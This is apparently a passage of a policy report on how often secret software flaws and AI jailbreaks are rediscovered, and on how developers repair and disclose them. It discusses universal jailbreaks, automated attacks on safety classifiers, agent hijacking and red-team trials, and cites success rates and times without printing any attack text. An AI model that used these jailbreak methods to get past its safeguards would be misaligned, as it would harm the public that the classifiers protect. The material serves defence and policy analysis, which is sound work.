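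The life expectancy and the yearly figure don't fit a single steady risk. If outsiders found 5.7 percent of the remaining flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies a steady loss of about 13.5 percent a year, so defenders of secrecy who quote only the 5.7 percent are using the more reassuring figure. The gap may exist because RAND measured life expectancy by following flaws from their discovery, but calculated the yearly figure by counting losses from a stockpile.

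Some people in the trade thought even the 6.9-year figure was far too high. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, put the average shelf life at about one year and the maximum at three. That was one seller's experience, but Exodus had recently supplied a Firefox zero-day to a police customer, so it did sell the kind of flaw that governments buy.

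RAND could compare its private collection only with public records. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of secrecy worry more about adversaries who find a flaw and also keep quiet. If a Russian agency had found one of the 207 flaws and told nobody, RAND would have counted that flaw as still secret. RAND also counted a flaw as lost when a friendly researcher found it and the maker fixed it, which takes a tool from the agency holding the flaw but protects the public. Ablon warned in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that the results apply only to similar collections, and said the ideal study would compare several private collections with one another.

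### The bug-report study

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 reports of flaws made to software makers and counted how many of the flaws a different party had also reported. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Found again | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
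| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. The project's records credit only Mehta with Heartbleed, so they miss the best-known rediscovery of all.

These numbers are corrected from the first version of the study, which gave 15 to 20 percent, a figure that still circulates through press reports such as The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that they had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. Herr and Schneier checked the Chrome records by hand and dropped the false matches. They also withdrew a claim about how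 many of the NSA's flaws others would find, because nobody outside government knows what those flaws are like.

Even in the corrected study, Herr and colleagues could observe rediscovery only between the first report of a flaw and its fix, because few people bother to report a flaw once a patch exists. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month. An intelligence agency may hold an unpatched flaw for years, and criminals who find the same flaw won't report it, so the agency's risk of rediscovery could be higher than the study's estimate. But the estimate could also be too high, because some pairs of finders weren't fully independent. A researcher who publishes one flaw in a program draws others to look there, and some bounty hunters report the same flaw under several names.

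### Why the answers differ

The studies examined different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from people who wanted working exploits, and about 60 percent were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues looked at open-source browsers and a phone operating system, which many researchers search for flaws to earn rewards, and some of the flaws they studied may never have been usable in an attack. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told them that second parties found 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws in its programmes but 28.1 percent of those one severity level lower. An agency that keeps only the best flaws should therefore expect a lower rediscovery rate than the average for all bug reports.

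The two teams also counted different events. RAND measured how often the public found flaws that one private group already knew about, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two parties, including Google's own staff and an outsider. Counting rules can change the rate considerably, even for one program. An earlier study found 4.6 percent for Chrome, less than half the later figure.

The little direct evidence about the NSA comes from a Shadow Brokers leak. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already discovered one, and the software's maker had patched it. That is a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues advised scepticism because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock of flaws the five represented.

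For flaws that an agency selected carefully before people used AI models to find them, 6 to 14 percent seems a reasonable estimate of the share that others find each year. The lower figure is RAND's estimate for a stockpile, and the upper figure is roughly the rate implied by RAND's estimate of a flaw's life expectancy.

### Twenty secret flaws

A small yearly risk for each flaw becomes a large risk for a collection. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a year. The chance that nobody else finds it is 1 − *r*. If discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody else finds any of 20 flaws is (1 − *r*)^20, so the chance that someone else finds at least one is 1 − (1 − *r*)^20.

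| *r* | Source of the rate | At least one of 20 found | Average number found | At least one, if half the finds are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND, stockpile | 69% | 1.1 | 44% |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 93% | 2.5 | 73% |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 99% | 4.4 | 90% |

The last column uses an assumption from a thought experiment by Herr and Schneier, that half of rediscovered flaws would be unusable or would be found by friendly or neutral parties. They called the result an educated guess at best. Some allowance of this kind is still worth making, because only a hostile finder harms the public.

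If an agency holds many flaws, someone else will almost certainly find at least one. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that the NSA held 50 to 250 flaws in a given year. With 50 flaws, even RAND's 5.7 percent rediscovery rate gives a 95 percent chance that someone else finds at least one.

This is why both sides can quote the same study. The VEP board considers flaws one at a time, and on RAND's stockpile figure each has about a 94 percent chance of staying secret for the year. But if the board withholds twenty flaws, others will probably find at least one of them that year, even if each decision was sensible on its own. The risk also grows with time. Over five years, roughly how long the NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a constant 5.7 percent annual chance of rediscovery adds up to 25 percent for a single flaw, and 12.7 percent a year adds up to 49 percent.

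The weak assumption is that others find each flaw independently. Suppose all 20 flaws are in the same part of one browser, and a researcher builds a good tool for searching that part. The researcher may find ten of them in a week or none at all. For the same average rate of rediscovery, this clustering makes an agency less likely to lose any flaws in a given year, but more likely to lose many at once.

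### When everyone searches with the same model

Both studies cover a period when people did most of the searching, using their own methods. Ablon noted that each researcher in the RAND group had particular skills and a particular focus. This variety presumably made two people less likely to find the same flaw, since people with different habits look in different places.

AI models remove much of that variety. Two strangers who give the same model the same code and ask it for security flaws are likely to get similar answers. A participant on the oss-sec mailing list (2026), where maintainers of open-source software discuss security, concluded that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes a message to the list in which Clemens Lang of Red Hat reported that independent groups using such models were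 sending in the same flaws before a fix was out.

The developers of Linux have changed their rules for reporting bugs found with AI. Their documentation now warns that these bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May 2026 that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". The project therefore wants people to report them publicly and directly to the relevant maintainers instead of to its private security list, Tom's Hardware reported.

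This evidence suggests that if a widely available model can find a flaw, someone else may find it within days or weeks, compared with years in the RAND collection. It doesn't give a rate that can be compared with the 2017 figures.

### What Mythos found

People are also finding far more flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the project's first month, about 50 partners used the company's Mythos model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. By comparison, Herr and colleagues' Firefox sample had 472 flaws from about five years, though it included only the more severe ones. Any agency that was keeping Firefox flaws secret in early 2026 had reason to check how many of them were still unfixed.

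Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its own search of open-source software up to 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

About one in eight reported flaws had a patch. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without the outside check, so some will be false alarms. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and in May several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also had many confirmed flaws that it hadn't yet reported. Although it was trying to disclose them, it ran the same risk as an intelligence agency that keeps flaws secret, because someone else could find them first.

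Anthropic's records already show others finding the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, and he expected more such collisions as the unreported findings age. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and was sceptical about other parts of the record. For example, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a group of flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. These doubts bear more on how dangerous the findings are than on whether there is a flood of them, since maintainers with no stake in Anthropic's numbers also describe one.

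Rediscovery doesn't always lead to an attack. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, according to CyberScoop (2026). That matches the rate for all flaws disclosed in the period. But these flaws had become public, so many users could defend themselves. A hostile intelligence service that finds a flaw in secret can use it against users who have no patch, and those attacks may go uncounted.

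### A faster supply for states too

AI also helps the agencies find flaws. The NSA reportedly used Mythos to look for them in Microsoft's software. If most Glasswing partners could each find hundreds of serious flaws in a month, an agency with the same model can presumably replace the four or five out of 20 that it might lose to rediscovery in a year at the Android rate. Some defenders of secrecy could conclude that rediscovery no longer matters much.

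When a criminal finds a flaw that the agency has kept secret, the agency can switch to another one, but hospitals and companies stay exposed until somebody reports the flaw or notices the attacks. Easily found replacements also strengthen Schneier's argument that an agency with a steady supply of flaws can do without the old ones. Together, these effects favour disclosing flaws that common models can find, or at least keeping them secret for a much shorter time.

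As AI helps find and fix the easier flaws, those that the models can't find may be fewer, harder to replace and less likely to be discovered by others, which would give an agency more reason to keep them secret. Nobody knows how long a given flaw will stay beyond the models' reach. Anthropic expected in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos, so a flaw that only one laboratory's model can find in spring may be within many people's reach by autumn.

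Before deciding whether to disclose a flaw, an agency could test whether public models can find it. It could give several models the code that contains the flaw, without hinting where to look, and run each model many times. If even one finds the flaw, the agency should assume that others have found it or soon will. If none does, the agency would have to repeat the test with every major release, because newer models might find it. The VEP requires a review of each retained flaw only once a year, which is slow when different people are reporting the same bug on the same day.

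In September 2026, Healey and Daniel called for changes to the VEP because of the expected flood of flaws, and their title includes the words "moving beyond". Daniel's opinion carries weight because he had defended limited secrecy in 2014. The two also recall that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because those flaws were so dangerous. If AI makes rediscovery more likely, NSA staff may favor disclosure more often.

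### Do people find the same jailbreaks?

No equivalent of either 2017 study exists for AI flaws. The limited evidence suggests that others find easy jailbreaks much sooner than hard ones.

Many flaws in AI models are easy to find. The research behind the clearinghouse proposal showed that people can make universal jailbreaks for some leading models by combining simple public techniques. An agency that kept such a jailbreak secret would mainly be hiding it from the developer.

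Flaws that are hard to find may stay secret much longer. UK AISI's automated technique was, as far as Anthropic and OpenAI knew, the first of its kind to beat their classifiers, and it was slow to reproduce even with the institute's help. An intelligence agency with such a technique might reasonably have expected to be the only one who had it for months. But the companies knew only about attacks they had noticed, and a hostile service with the same technique would have tried to avoid detection.

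The Fable 5 case is harder to interpret, because Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak so soon after others had tested the model at length. Perhaps the earlier testers all missed it, which would suggest that skilled people searching the same model often find different things. Or some of them may have seen that Fable 5 would repair code on request and thought it harmless. Nobody has published enough to tell which happened.

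When models from several companies share a weakness, more people could find it. If an agency holds a method that works on both Claude and ChatGPT, someone who has only ever tested ChatGPT could discover it. Someone testing Firefox would rarely discover a secret flaw in Chrome, unless the two browsers share code. But a general method may produce a different attack text for each model, so a text that works on one model can fail on another even when the method works on both.

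An unrelated update to a hosted model can also stop a jailbreak from working before anyone else has found it. This hurts the agency much as rediscovery would, but it leaves the public safer. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. An agency that tracks only how many of its jailbreaks still work would mistake these accidental fixes for discoveries by others.

### How to measure it

Measuring how often others rediscover AI flaws requires a rule for when two jailbreaks are the same. With software, two reports describe one flaw if a single correction removes both. Two jailbreaks may differ in every word and still exploit one weakness, so researchers who compared exact texts would find almost no rediscovery. Rediscovery would seem very common if they instead counted every attack that puts a forbidden request inside a story as the same one. A workable rule would be to treat two jailbreaks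 as the same if a classifier trained on one also blocks the other, which developers could check as part of their normal repairs.

The quickest way to measure rediscovery would be to compare the findings of teams that have already tested the same model. CAISI and UK AISI both attacked Anthropic's classifiers. If one institute found 20 weaknesses in a given version and the other, working separately, found five of those 20, the rediscovery rate would be 25 percent over the period of the test. Anthropic has the reports needed to make this comparison, but it hasn't said which institute found which flaw. The two institutes also cooperate, so the comparison would have to exclude any flaw that one had told the other about. The result would still apply only to two skilled teams with special access, and ordinary criminals would probably find fewer of the same weaknesses.

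Over a longer period, developers could keep a dated record of every jailbreak, with the model version, the finder and any later report of the same weakness. They would need to retry old jailbreaks on each new version to tell accidental repairs from deliberate ones. Anthropic already keeps part of such a record for software bugs. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's entries distinguish bugs its own models found twice from bugs that were already known or that someone else had reported. Anthropic lowered several of its November totals after finding many duplicates among its own models' finds. Without that distinction, a laboratory running the same model thousands of times would mistake its own repeat finds for independent discoveries, much as Herr and colleagues did at first with Google's testing system.

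The record also shows how an agency could supply evidence without revealing its flaws. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals them, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them when it published the original. An agency could deposit hashes of its retained flaws with an inspector. When a flaw later became public, the inspector could verify how long the agency had held it, and after some years the government could publish a rediscovery rate. Changing one word changes the whole hash, so the agency would still have to show the inspector its jailbreaks before anyone could judge whether a differently worded attack used the same weakness.

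## Can a disclosed AI flaw be fixed?

Telling a developer about a flaw protects people only if the developer can do something about it. A software maker can usually issue a patch. An AI developer can instead retrain the model, update a safety classifier, ban accounts or restrict who may use the model.

### A patch and its substitutes

| Response | How fast it reaches users | What it closes | Cost to legitimate users |
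|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | When each user installs it, which can take years | The flaw itself | Usually none, though an update can break a working system |
| Retraining the model | Usually with the next version, months later | Many attacks, including some that nobody has reported, but not all | Somewhat more refusals |
| Updating a classifier | At once for a hosted model, after days or weeks of preparation | The reported attack and some that resemble it | Very low for some subjects, noticeable for others |
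| Banning accounts | At once, for one attacker | Nothing, so the next attacker can use the same flaw | Some security researchers lose access |
| Restricting access | At once, for everyone outside an approved group | Nothing, but fewer people can reach the flaw | Everyone outside the group loses the restricted abilities |

Fixing a hosted model reveals less about the flaw than patching installed software does. Attackers can't compare the old and new versions of a classifier, because both stay on the developer's servers. Those who already had an attack may notice that it has stopped working, but others learn very little from the fix.

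Preparing the repair is the slow part. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in one business day, but those included ordinary bugs. Fable 5's new classifier took more than two weeks, including the talks with officials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that four private testing organisations began attacking the model on 3 June 2026 and that the company dealt with all their findings before launch. Each of those repairs therefore took about five weeks at most. Developers rarely publish repair times for individual jailbreaks, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper complain that neither officials nor the public can tell how quickly companies respond.

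Retraining can have a broader effect. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. But Astra and its safeguards also refused more harmless requests. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the outside tester SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biological requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent.

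A new model can also be less safe than its predecessor in some ways. GPT-5.6 Sol handled dangerous biological requests slightly less safely than GPT-5.5, though it refused far fewer harmless ones. A developer therefore has to retest old jailbreaks on each new model, even those it fixed in the last one.

Banning accounts works best against attackers who need a lot of help. OpenAI expects serious hacking to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model, which gives the company many chances to notice it. But a banned attacker can try to open another account, and defenders often make the same requests as attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason, and the company offers verified defenders a separate programme with fewer restrictions.

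Such restrictions also limit legitimate users. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra completed 92 percent of the tasks that required a demonstration exploit under the settings for approved defenders, but only 2.4 percent under the standard safeguards. A security engineer without approval can therefore get almost no help from Astra with such tasks.

### The attack or the weakness behind it

Blocking the exact text of a jailbreak does little good if an attacker can reword it. According to CNAS, rewording often works because a model learns from examples where to draw the line between acceptable and dangerous requests. More examples make the line more accurate, but it will always be wrong in some places, and attackers search for those.

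OpenAI was able to block a known jailbreak of GPT-5.6, but testers kept finding others. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one got past all the safeguards on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and after further work by OpenAI it succeeded on none. UK AISI attacked the model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported attack, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

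Companies disagree with outside researchers about how hard it is to fix the underlying weakness. Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit a disclosure programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

The tests of Astra give the researchers some support. OpenAI retried cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing, and none led to a working exploit on its benchmark. Systematic variations on known attacks failed too, which suggests that the repairs covered more than the original wording. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI found more jailbreaks when it searched for new techniques, and it then worked to block them. The evidence is also less independent than for the two previous models,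 because the safeguards chapter of OpenAI's card does not report any attacks by UK AISI.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

If testers can always find another jailbreak, measuring how long it takes them is more useful than checking whether they can. By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The institute compared two leading models, which it did not name, released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that got the older model to help with biological misuse. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The attacks worked on 98 percent of forbidden requests for the older model and 89 percent for the newer.

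This fortyfold increase was in one of the most heavily defended subjects. On one model, the AI Security Institute needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only ten minutes for another kind of request. In a public competition to attack AI agents, more capable models were barely harder to break than less capable ones. The institute concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This is encouraging for disclosure, because it means a company can improve its defences if it has the information and chooses to act on it.

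The jailbreaking times published in 2026 are also in hours, though mostly for hacking requests. UK AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. Jailbreaking Fable 5 took the institute hours or days, depending on the length of the task.

These figures don't show that progress has stopped. Hacking is harder to police than biological weapons because so many legitimate users ask similar questions. Attackers have also improved, notably through the automated technique that UK AISI announced in February. If a better attacker still needs six hours, the defence may have improved as well.

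They also don't show how well the repairs worked. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept UK AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

### Anthropic's January trial

The most detailed public figures on resistance to attack come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how paid testers tried to make protected Claude models answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if, under a scoring guide, it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The company called an attack a high-risk flaw if it worked on more than five questions, and reported separately on attacks that worked on all eight.

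| Version of the defence | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Attacks that worked on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, January 2026 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find and must have worked on six or seven of the eight questions. Anthropic required a universal jailbreak to work on all eight, so it could say that nobody had found one. Elsewhere the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a subject, and the flaw might well meet that standard.

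The trial was also too small to show that the final version was much stronger. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk flaws and one attack that worked on all eight questions. Testers found one high-risk flaw and no such attack, but luck could account for much of the difference. The zero for the third version calls for similar caution, because experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

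The evidence on harmless requests is stronger. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05 percent of requests, compared with 0.38 percent for the first published version. These figures include correct blocks, so wrongful refusals would have been even rarer. Classifiers can therefore cause users little disruption when they cover a narrow subject. Those that cover hacking can cause more, as Fable 5's new classifier did when it began blocking ordinary coding more often.

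A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and 32 percent with the other. A repair that leaves only attacks like these still gives people some protection. But newer attacks may not weaken the model in this way. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 percent on hacking with the best automated jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it.

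Later trials have had similar results. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a bug bounty before Fable 5's release found no universal jailbreak in about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours, though it did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within about two days of the release. Another group may therefore find a flaw that a long search missed, and the developer still needs to hear about it.

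### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer cannot apply any of the repairs in the table to a copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer, and users can cheaply remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. The AI Security Institute needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

Jailbreaks of open-weight models are therefore less important than they sound, because people can get forbidden answers from a downloaded copy without a secret jailbreak. If a government finds one, keeping it secret protects almost nobody, and telling the developer helps only with later versions. Developers might improve those versions by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Early results suggest that this can keep a model from learning some harmful skills without making it generally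 less useful, but it is unclear how precisely developers can do this.

Agent hijacking is more serious, because the person running the copy is the victim. If a government tells only the developer, companies that keep using the old version stay exposed, but publishing the attack would also inform criminals. It would be better to warn the developer and the largest known operators privately, then publish advice that leaves out the attack text. Operators can limit what their agents may do without approval, or add their own filters, even though they can't repair the model.

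Open-weight models also limit how long a repair to a hosted model matters. The institute cited outside estimates that they were about four to eight months behind the best closed models in late 2025. Once a downloadable model can give the same dangerous help, an attacker no longer needs to jailbreak the hosted one. The institute still sees value in the delay, because governments and companies can use those months to prepare. A government that holds a jailbreak of a leading model therefore has a reason to report it early, while a repair can still keep attackers from getting that help.

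### One flaw, several companies

If a jailbreak works on models from several developers, reporting it to only one of them leaves the others' users exposed. The danger increases if the finder publishes the jailbreak once the first developer has fixed its model. For software, CERT/CC coordinates warnings to all the affected makers.

AI developers have the beginnings of such an arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about flaws. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want members to use it more and publish how much they use it. A developer outside the agreement might not hear about the flaws that members share.

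A government institute that already has access to several companies' models could warn all the affected developers at once, but it would have to decide how long to wait for the slowest before warning the public. If one company repaired its model in a week and another never answered, waiting for both could delay the public warning indefinitely. A fixed deadline, as in software disclosure, would prevent that delay, but an open-weight model with the same weakness would remain exposed after the deadline.

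### When disclosure protects more than it exposes

The case for disclosure is strongest when an AI product's flaw lies in ordinary software or a faulty setting. The developer can fix such a flaw completely, and if the product is hosted, the fix protects all users at once. The case is nearly as clear for a reliable way to hijack a hosted agent, even if the fix is incomplete, because the victims are the developer's own customers and can't protect themselves from an attack they don't know about.

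Privately telling a developer about a jailbreak of its hosted model carries very little risk, because the only additional people who learn of the attack are those who can block it, although they could leak it. The chance that a fix will be incomplete is therefore a weak reason not to tell the developer. It is a better reason to delay publication, since a published attack can help people find variations that the fix missed.

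It is less certain how much private disclosure protects the public. If hundreds of equally effective jailbreaks remain, blocking one hardly slows an attacker. However, an agency with that many alternatives would lose little by reporting one.

Retests could show how much a repair slows attackers. Suppose experts break a model in six hours and report the attack, and the developer fixes the flaw. If they need another six hours to break the repaired model, the repair has closed one route but left the model about as easy to break as before. If they need sixty hours, the repair has made the model harder for every attacker to break. For a fair comparison, equally skilled testers would need the same access and tools both times, and would have to try variations of the old attack as well as new ones. They would also need to measure how many harmless requests the model refuses before and after the repair,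 because a developer can make almost any model harder to break by having it refuse more.

UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6, so they may already have much of this information. They have reported that the institute's attacks often succeeded within hours, but not whether each round took longer than the one before.

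## Does it matter which agency holds the finding?

A developer can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, so whether a flaw gets fixed may depend on who finds it. UK AISI and CAISI, both civilian bodies, have reported flaws to American developers. The NSA, an intelligence agency, kept the Windows flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years. These cases alone don't establish that civilian testers are more likely than intelligence agencies to disclose what they find.

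But intelligence agencies disclose serious flaws too. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a flaw in older versions of Windows that could have let a worm spread by itself, as WannaCry did. Microsoft credited the report to Britain's NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In January 2020 Microsoft patched a flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and credited the NSA with reporting it.

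An intelligence agency, unlike a civilian institute, has a use for a flaw besides disclosing it. But a civilian institute could pass the flaw to someone who has such a use, so it matters who else learns of a finding, who may use it and who oversees this.

### GCHQ's boards and their inspector

Britain largely lets its intelligence agencies decide whether to disclose the software flaws they find, but an outside office inspects the process. GCHQ and the NCSC first published their Equities Process in November 2018 and acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw.

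Each flaw goes first to a technical panel with members from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Harder cases go to an Equity Board. A senior civil servant chairs the board, which brings in other departments as required. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive supervises both bodies. Officials review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

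GCHQ's test for keeping a flaw secret resembles the American one. According to IPCO's *The Equities Process*, GCHQ may retain a flaw only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit". Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave another reason for secrecy in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. He said disclosure can leave a product's users less safe. That could happen if attackers learn of a flaw the maker can't patch.

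Britain differs from the United States mainly in who decides. Commerce, Treasury and State have permanent seats on the American board, whereas the people who decide in Britain seem to come almost entirely from intelligence agencies. Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained about this in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* and wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations. SecurityWeek saw little difference between the two countries, and called the choice in both "effectively an arbitrary intelligence agency decision".

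Britain has an inspector from outside the agencies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) is a watchdog under a senior judge that also oversees British surveillance. GCHQ's director invited it to examine the process in November 2018, and regulations made this a legal duty from 8 December 2022. Inspectors visited GCHQ twice in 2019 and recommended changes to how it makes decisions, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. But neither GCHQ nor IPCO appears to publish a count of flaws disclosed or retained, so the British public knows very little about the results of those decisions. The United States has no equivalent inspector, although the intelligence committees in Congress receive classified figures.

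The British definition of an equity could cover AI flaws found by other agencies, because it includes any vulnerability "known to GCHQ". If UK AISI tells the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, about a new way to hijack an AI agent, then GCHQ knows about it, and on a literal reading the equities process applies. GCHQ has not said publicly whether it reads the definition this way, or whether it counts a jailbreak as a vulnerability.

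### How civilian is UK AISI?

UK AISI has always been a civilian body, but it has moved closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 the government abolished the science ministry that had housed the institute and moved AI policy and dealings with the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). In September the institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

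The institute also has many partners in security work. It assesses risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and studies criminal misuse with the Home Office, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. It is also planning with the NCSC how Britain should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, as the Cabinet Office pointed out in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials planning for it would need to know how attackers hijack agents, and spies would want the same information.

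None of this shows that British intelligence uses the institute's findings. The partnerships have defensive purposes, and GCHQ has people who can attack AI models without the institute's help. But the institute has not published a rule on what its partners may do with an attack once they have it.

UK AISI's access to models now depends on diplomacy as well as on the companies. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reported several weeks of talks with the developers and the American government to keep early access. The institute was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the American government can help secure access, it can presumably also help block it, so UK AISI may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass that government. It would have less reason to hesitate over reporting them privately to the developer.

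Narayan's statement also describes two pilot programmes in which the civilian Government Cyber Unit used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. These teams were defending their own systems, so keeping the flaws secret would only have hurt them.

### China's two-day rule

China's government can learn early about flaws that companies find. A regulation issued by three Chinese agencies in July 2021, and in force since that September, requires companies to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A firm operating in China must report a flaw before patching it or disclosing it publicly, according to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, lists the 48-hour deadline as current law.

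The regulation also has ordinary defensive purposes. It penalizes companies that fail to patch reported flaws and people who abuse unpatched ones, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. Any government trying to protect its networks would want to know which products are vulnerable.

In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced the reports from the industry ministry's database to China's national computer emergency centre. The centre shares reports with partners, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which runs hacking operations abroad. In Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China*, Cary observed that companies still pay researchers for flaws, so the state benefits from a search private firms fund.

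The authorities have enforced the rule. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered Log4Shell and reported it to the software's maintainers, as coordinated disclosure requires. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry.

The route from vulnerability reports to Chinese hackers is well documented, but it is harder to show that the rule gave them more zero-days. Microsoft reported in 2022 that groups based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year, and thought this probably reflected the new rule. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* accepted that explanation. But researchers can count only detected attacks, and the timing alone can't separate the rule from growing skill or spending, so the size of its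 effect is a guess. The state also had access to flaws before 2021. The security company Recorded Future concluded in 2017 that the intelligence ministry could pick out useful ones from a national vulnerability database. It later found that the database's managers had altered publication dates, apparently to hide this.

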